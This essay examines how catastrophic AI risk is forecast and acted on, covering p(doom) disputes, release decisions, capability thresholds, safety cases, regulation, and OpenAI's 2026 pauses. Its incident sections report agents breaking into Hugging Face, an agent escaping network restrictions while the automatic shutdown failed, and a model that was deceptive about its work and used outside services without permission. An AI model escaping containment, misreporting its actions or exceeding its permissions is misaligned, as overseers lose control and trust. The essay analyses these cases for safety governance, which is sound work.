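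For example, a forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% might say it would be 5% if an AI system escaped its developer's control for a month before 2030. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such an escape, his estimate of the risk without one before 2030 has to be about 0.56%, because 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%. In 2030 he will know whether the escape happened, and others can check whether he changes his forecast as he said he would.

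McCaslin and colleagues asked a small group of superforecasters how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of extinction risk. On average, the questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The result is promising, but it measures how much people expect to learn. Events by 2030 can show whether the 10% was reasonable but not whether the 5% was, and the 5% is the part of the forecast about the catastrophe.

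### Language models as forecasters

Experts are expensive and soon tire of answering hundreds of questions. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which several frontier models estimate the risk of catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. The institute also asks how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

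Harford reports that the models forecast a less than 0.5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030 and a less than 5% chance by 2050. The human panel's forecasts of 0.3% and 2% are consistent with these limits, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the models can find the human forecasts during their research and were trained on text from the same public debate. Harford sees more value in the forecasts of smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, because people will be able to check those.

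The institute justifies the project by saying that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's own forecasting test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the test's questions have resolved, mostly ones with short deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the short record is still a weakness in a project that makes predictions for 2050.

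*AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the leads was small enough to be due to chance. It argues that studies claiming equality are hard to trust when they test models on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

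SaferAI's ransomware study is the most direct comparison so far between a language model and human experts at estimating risk. The model's estimates fell far below the experts'. Murray and colleagues recommend checking models against human experts before using them as substitutes. Passing such a check would show only that a model can reproduce the experts' judgements, which could themselves be wrong.

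### The dispute over a single number

People in the field call their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The term reached a wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

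In November 2026 an essay in Breakthrough Journal argued against this way of discussing AI. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse. They accept that AI brings serious risks, but want people to examine the actual paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. They argue that new risks, examined this way, usually turn out to resemble old ones and to have more ordinary remedies. They also reject extinction as the standard. A nuclear war that AI helped start could kill billions without killing everyone, and people debating p(doom) may overlook it.

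Narayanan and Kapoor object on grounds of legitimacy. A government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and "experts feel that the risk is about 10%" is not a justification they could examine. The numbers also mislead officials. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her own estimate was only 15%. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in October 2026, they wrote that the estimates were no more rigorous than two years earlier. The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless," as quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

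The main argument on the other side is that a decision about safety implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The measure is then worth its price if the chance is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $100 trillion is $100 billion. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. If someone writes the figure down, others can ask where it came from.

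The critics rely on unstated probabilities too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary. Someone who thought the risk was 10% would find it hard to call those restrictions unnecessary. The essay in Breakthrough Journal says that far-fetched dangers have received too much attention, which is a claim about how likely they are.

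Part of the disagreement is about how forecasts are presented. *We're all going to die?* accepts a probability as long as everyone understands that it expresses someone's confidence and is not like lottery odds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing either, but they want each forecast to come with the method and evidence behind it, and they praise the tournament for doing this.

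The harder disagreement is about whether the forecasts are informative enough to use. At a threshold of 0.2%, three quarters of the tournament's AI specialists and more than half of its superforecasters would approve the $100 billion measure, so the eightfold gap between their medians would not change the decision. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters' figure may be a vast overestimate. If the true chance were one in a million, the measure would prevent an expected loss of only $50 million, and the government could not learn from any record of past forecasts whether the chance was that low.

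## Acting on a predicted risk

A developer with a forecast still has to decide whether to release a model, cancel it or spend more time testing it. The simplest method is to compare expected values. If a release would bring a benefit of 10 and a disaster would do harm of 1,000, measured in the same unit, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10.

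### The value of waiting

That rule ignores the option to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this option in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice between preserving and developing a natural area such as a forest. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it can't undo that. If he may learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, keeping it has extra value because he can still use what he learns. This is true even if he cares only about the average result and doesn't particularly dislike risk.

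Suppose the chance that an AI model causes the disaster is either 0 or 1.6%, and its developer thinks the two are equally likely. The average is 0.8%, so under the simple rule the developer would release the model. Further tests would show which figure is right, but they would also delay the release and reduce its benefit from 10 to 7.

| Decision | Result if the chance is 0 | Expected result if the chance is 1.6% | Average |
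|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Test first, and release only if the chance is 0 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better (3.5 versus 2) because it lets the developer cancel the dangerous model. A developer that would release the model regardless of the test results would gain nothing from the tests and lose 3.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice. The developer would do better to release the model immediately if the delay reduced the benefit by more than 6 instead of 3, or if the tests provided no information. In the second case, the expected loss would still be 8 but the benefit would be only 7, so the developer would have to cancel a release that had been worth 2 before the delay. Most real tests provide some information but miss some dangers. If the tests in this example never flagged a safe model, they would have to catch at least two thirds of dangerous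 ones to be worth the delay.

Some facts about a model emerge only when people use it, so a developer might first release it to 1% of its customers. If the danger is proportional to use, this lowers the chance of disaster during the trial from 1.6% to 0.016%. But because a disaster is so unlikely during the trial, the trial will almost never show whether the model can cause one. It is informative only if it produces near misses or other warning signs and somebody is looking for them.

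### Thresholds agreed in advance

A developer that sees its test results before deciding how much risk to accept can talk itself into accepting whatever level it finds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order in risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before measuring the risk against them.

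Capability thresholds are an attempt to act on predicted risks from AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to not releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with software tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

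A company can apply such a threshold without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which is useful when experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. But the threshold only determines when OpenAI must act, and someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

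METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's current policy, found that developers had also set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved inadequate. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to holding back only if it is ahead of its competitors.

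The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering how its models could cause harm, the evidence and the safeguards. When it releases a new model, it describes what has changed since the last report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. A report published every few months may also come too late to affect a model that has been on sale for weeks.

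Anthropic's reason for the change is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In the example above, waiting was worthwhile because cancelling the model prevented a disaster. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, cancelling does much less to prevent one. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so they may all release models that each would have preferred to hold back.

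Common rules could remove that difficulty. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

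Perplexity is a rough guide to danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

### Safety cases and reviews by stage

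A threshold sets the point at which a developer needs safeguards, and the developer can use a safety case to argue that those safeguards are sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

For the agent that manages a customer database, the main claim might be that it will not permanently destroy the records. One supporting claim would be that staff can always restore them from a backup. The evidence might be 300 trial restorations without a failure, which by the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The argument would also have to state its assumptions, such as that the agent can't obtain the backup's password. If somebody later gives the agent that password,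 the supporting claim no longer holds, and the company has to stop the agent or find new evidence.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge at each level and make a safety case harder to complete than in aviation or nuclear power.

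According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, keep records that an agent can't alter, and stop work if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. Senior staff would have to approve each run, and others would write dissents in the form of pre-mortems. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no safety case for releasing the finished model.

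OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers the later stages. It describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it in sandboxes, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. OpenAI reviews the model's safety before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
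| Research and training | Isolated computers without live internet access | Sandboxes, which OpenAI keeps attacking to find gaps |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | More of the internet, internal messages and code | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Public use | Customers and their software | Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale |

Moving in stages is a form of waiting, since OpenAI gathers evidence at each stage before it takes a larger risk. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal tests, so a review before public release would have come too late to stop them. The first stage therefore needs its own safety case.

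### What the law requires

Most duties to report incidents begin after something has gone wrong, but lawmakers have also begun to require developers to assess risks beforehand. The EU AI Act requires this for the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, or it can choose another method and justify it.

Companies that sign the code agree to consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must model how the harm could happen, then estimate its probability and severity. An estimate in words, such as "unlikely, with high impact", is enough if the method behind it is up to date.

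The companies must also define levels of risk in advance, usually by capability, and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it, or restrict or withhold the model. This is close to the analytical strategy that Rasmussen described for nuclear power. The main weakness is that each company proposes its own levels, although the EU's AI Office can challenge them.

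California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to that harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

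These definitions set a minimum size for the harm but no probability at which a developer has to act. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is material.

A company may also work with several definitions at once. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than California's. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews this document at least once a year and must update it if a model's abilities change materially. Because new models arrive every few months, the update requirement will probably matter more than the yearly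 review.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back work or a product four times in August and September 2026, in some cases after a forecast and in others after an accident.

| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Forecast that it might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| Announced 18 August | Pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and keep the largest planned run on hold | The breach of Hugging Face and the forecast about Astra |
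| After 20 September | Pause training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | An agent's escape from its network restrictions |
| Reported 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |

The decision of 7 August is the clearest example of feedforward control. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that tests had suggested Astra might reach the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at that level, so OpenAI knew what to do before the model had caused an accident. But OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face less than three weeks earlier, and that incident may have made its leaders more willing to act on the forecast.

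Both the breach and the evidence about Astra led to the longer list of measures that followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents them as separate developments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have accepted those costs and delays because of the forecast alone.

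In the September pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the system that restricted its internet access and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. The pause was feedback control, since it responded to an event that had already happened. But the escape seems to have done little harm, so this was an acceptable way for OpenAI to learn, and the fixes may help prevent a worse escape in the future.

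GPT-6.1 Astra had not caused an accident in public use. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI was therefore acting on a prediction that the model would misbehave with customers.

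Withholding the model is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI lost some time and money, but it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a flagship product to sell. It also hoped to train a better successor from the same base model. A harder test would be whether a company withholds a model that customers want and that performs well in every ordinary way, but that has a small chance of causing a disaster.

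When OpenAI proposed common thresholds, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### How layered defences decay

A developer has to keep its safeguards working, even though one may fail without any visible sign. Rasmussen warns that workers look for ways to save effort and that their managers press them to save money. Workers keep the shortcuts that seem harmless, and over the years the safeguards weaken without anyone deciding to make the system dangerous.

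One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, its load, the harbour procedure and the timetable. Each was trying to do an ordinary job efficiently, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that such accidents come from a steady drift towards danger under competitive pressure, not from several independent faults coinciding by chance.

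Suppose an AI company's agents attempt something disastrous 100 times a year, and four independent safeguards each miss one attempt in ten. All four will fail together about once a century. If the company switches off one safeguard to save money, it should expect a disaster every ten years. But there is still a 90% chance of no disaster in the next year, so the manager who made the cut will probably seem to have saved money without making the company less safe.

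Monitoring is an obvious target for cuts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Managers can see the extra computing every day, but on most days they would notice no difference without the monitoring.

The escape of 20 September showed how a broken layer can stay hidden. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The next layer, an automatic shutdown, then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity after a likely violation of a critical security boundary if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The alert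 came early enough to meet that standard.

Staff would have had to test the shutdown to find this fault beforehand. Counting accidents would not have revealed it, because a run that never needs the shutdown looks the same whether the shutdown works or not. Suppose a shutdown mechanism breaks about once a year. If staff test it once a month, each fault lasts about half a month before they find it, so the mechanism is out of order about 4% of the time. Daily tests reduce this to about 0.14%. Each test has to run from the alert until the model stops, since every part may work separately while the connection between two of them is broken.

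OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to install their own shutdown mechanism. This should remove one source of delay, but a person or a monitor still has to give the order. If every project relies on Control Room, a single fault in it may also leave all of them unable to shut down their models.

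A company can also look for decay by recording how many layers each dangerous attempt got through, how many runs went ahead without full monitoring, and how long staff took to respond to planted alerts. If attempts that used to stop at the first layer begin to reach the third, the company has a warning even though no harm has occurred.

Adding more safeguards may not help for long. Rasmussen notes that people adapt to a wider safety margin by operating closer to its edge. A developer with a stronger sandbox may therefore feel free to test more dangerous models in it. Rasmussen thinks making the limits of safe operation visible to the people doing the work is more promising. For example, a screen could show which safeguards are active on each run, and the software could block a run from starting if one is missing.

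### The case for resilience

Some critics, such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky in *Searching for Safety* (1988), would put less effort into predicting disasters and more into coping with them. Wildavsky called predicting and preventing dangers "anticipation", and the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted "resilience". He argued that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen, so a society that tries to prevent them all will spend most of its money on ones that never would have. It will also give up the knowledge and wealth that come from trying things, which might have protected it against dangers nobody imagined.

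In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that strict limits on who may develop it can create single points of failure, because a society that relies on keeping a dangerous ability secret is unprepared once the secret gets out. They would rather people use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

Resilience can change the decision about a release. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a government's preparations would cut the damage from a disaster from 1,000 to 500. Releasing the model now would then be worth 6 on average, while waiting would still be worth 3.5. Even if the developer knew that a model had a 1.6% chance of causing the disaster, it would be worth releasing, since the expected loss of 8 would be less than the benefit of 10.

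But resilience works only if people survive and can still act. A backup lets a company recover from a deletion, and stocks of protective equipment could limit the deaths from a pandemic. Nothing comparable would let people recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. Resilience also takes some foresight, because someone has to choose what to back up or stockpile. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mostly about how likely the unrecoverable failures are, which is where the evidence is weakest.

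### The cost of false alarms

A developer that acts on forecasts will sometimes hold back a safe model. Suppose ten of every 1,000 models are dangerous, each with a 1.6% chance of causing the disaster, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag nine dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so 11 of every 12 flagged models will be safe.

With the earlier figures, cancelling a dangerous model saves 6 and delaying a safe one costs 3, so acting on every alarm would save 54 and cost 297. If an accurate second test cost only 0.3 per model, retesting all 108 flagged models would cost about 32, less than the 54 saved. The first alarm should therefore lead to a cheap response, with long delays only for models that fail again. But if the disaster would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, cancelling the nine dangerous models would save 1,350, and acting on every alarm would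 be worthwhile even without a second test.

False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as an example of exaggerated fear. OpenAI could reply that a limited delay was a small drawback compared with the benefit of having time to study the danger, but people will find that argument less persuasive if a developer gives many such warnings.

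### When the forecaster profits from the release

A company that earns money from a model has a reason to underestimate the model's risk. Suppose releasing the model would earn the company 10, and a disaster would cost 1,000, of which the company would bear only 300. If the chance of disaster is 1.6%, the company can expect to gain 5.2 from the release, while society as a whole can expect to lose 6.

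A company might also move the threshold. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's dropped pledge shows how far a voluntary rule can change. Its new policy depends on Anthropic making a strong argument for safety, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is good.

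California has sued OpenAI over this conflict of interest, alleging that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI can point to the September pause, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a company that sometimes accepts such a disadvantage may still underestimate risks when the disadvantage would be greater.

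Outside assessors are one remedy. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the access OpenAI gave was much narrower than promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to its employees.

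The terms for publishing results are more encouraging. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will know that something is missing, though they may not know how serious it is.

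### When a safety case collects only favourable evidence

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a fuel leak caused a fire on a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful one would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

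The dissents in OpenAI's guidelines are a sensible response if their writers have the time, access and authority to delay a run. The assessors can also test the company's claims directly. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect such behavior. A safety case that withstands such testing deserves more confidence than one checked only by its makers.

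Neither measure guarantees that anyone will think of the right objection. The guidelines call for a complete account of the remaining risks, but Mowshowitz worries about relying on such lists. The 2026 incidents support his concern, since OpenAI had believed that agents in its sandbox could not communicate with one another. A safety case should therefore also describe how the developer will respond when an unlisted failure occurs, and how quickly it can stop the system.

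### Why successful prevention leaves no proof

If a developer cancels a dangerous model and no disaster follows, outsiders can't tell whether the decision prevented one. A model with a 1.6% chance of causing a disaster would, if released, cause none 98.4% of the time. A release without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the model was safe. A developer that had thought the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous should raise its confidence that it was safe only from 50% to 50.4%.

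People had the same argument after the start of the year 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. When few serious failures occurred, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Critics of the effort pointed to countries that had prepared less and still had little trouble. Defenders answered that those countries benefited from repairs software companies had made for everyone.

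Programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what software failed. A developer can do something similar by keeping a cancelled model and testing it in simulations. It can check whether the model takes the steps that would lead to the predicted disaster, though it can't observe the disaster. Before deciding whether to cancel the model, the developer should write down what it expects the tests to show, so that it can't later count every result as proof that it was right.

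Voters seem to give governments little credit for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the party in power for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An AI company's managers face a similar temptation to undervalue prevention, because a safeguard that has worked for years can look unnecessary.
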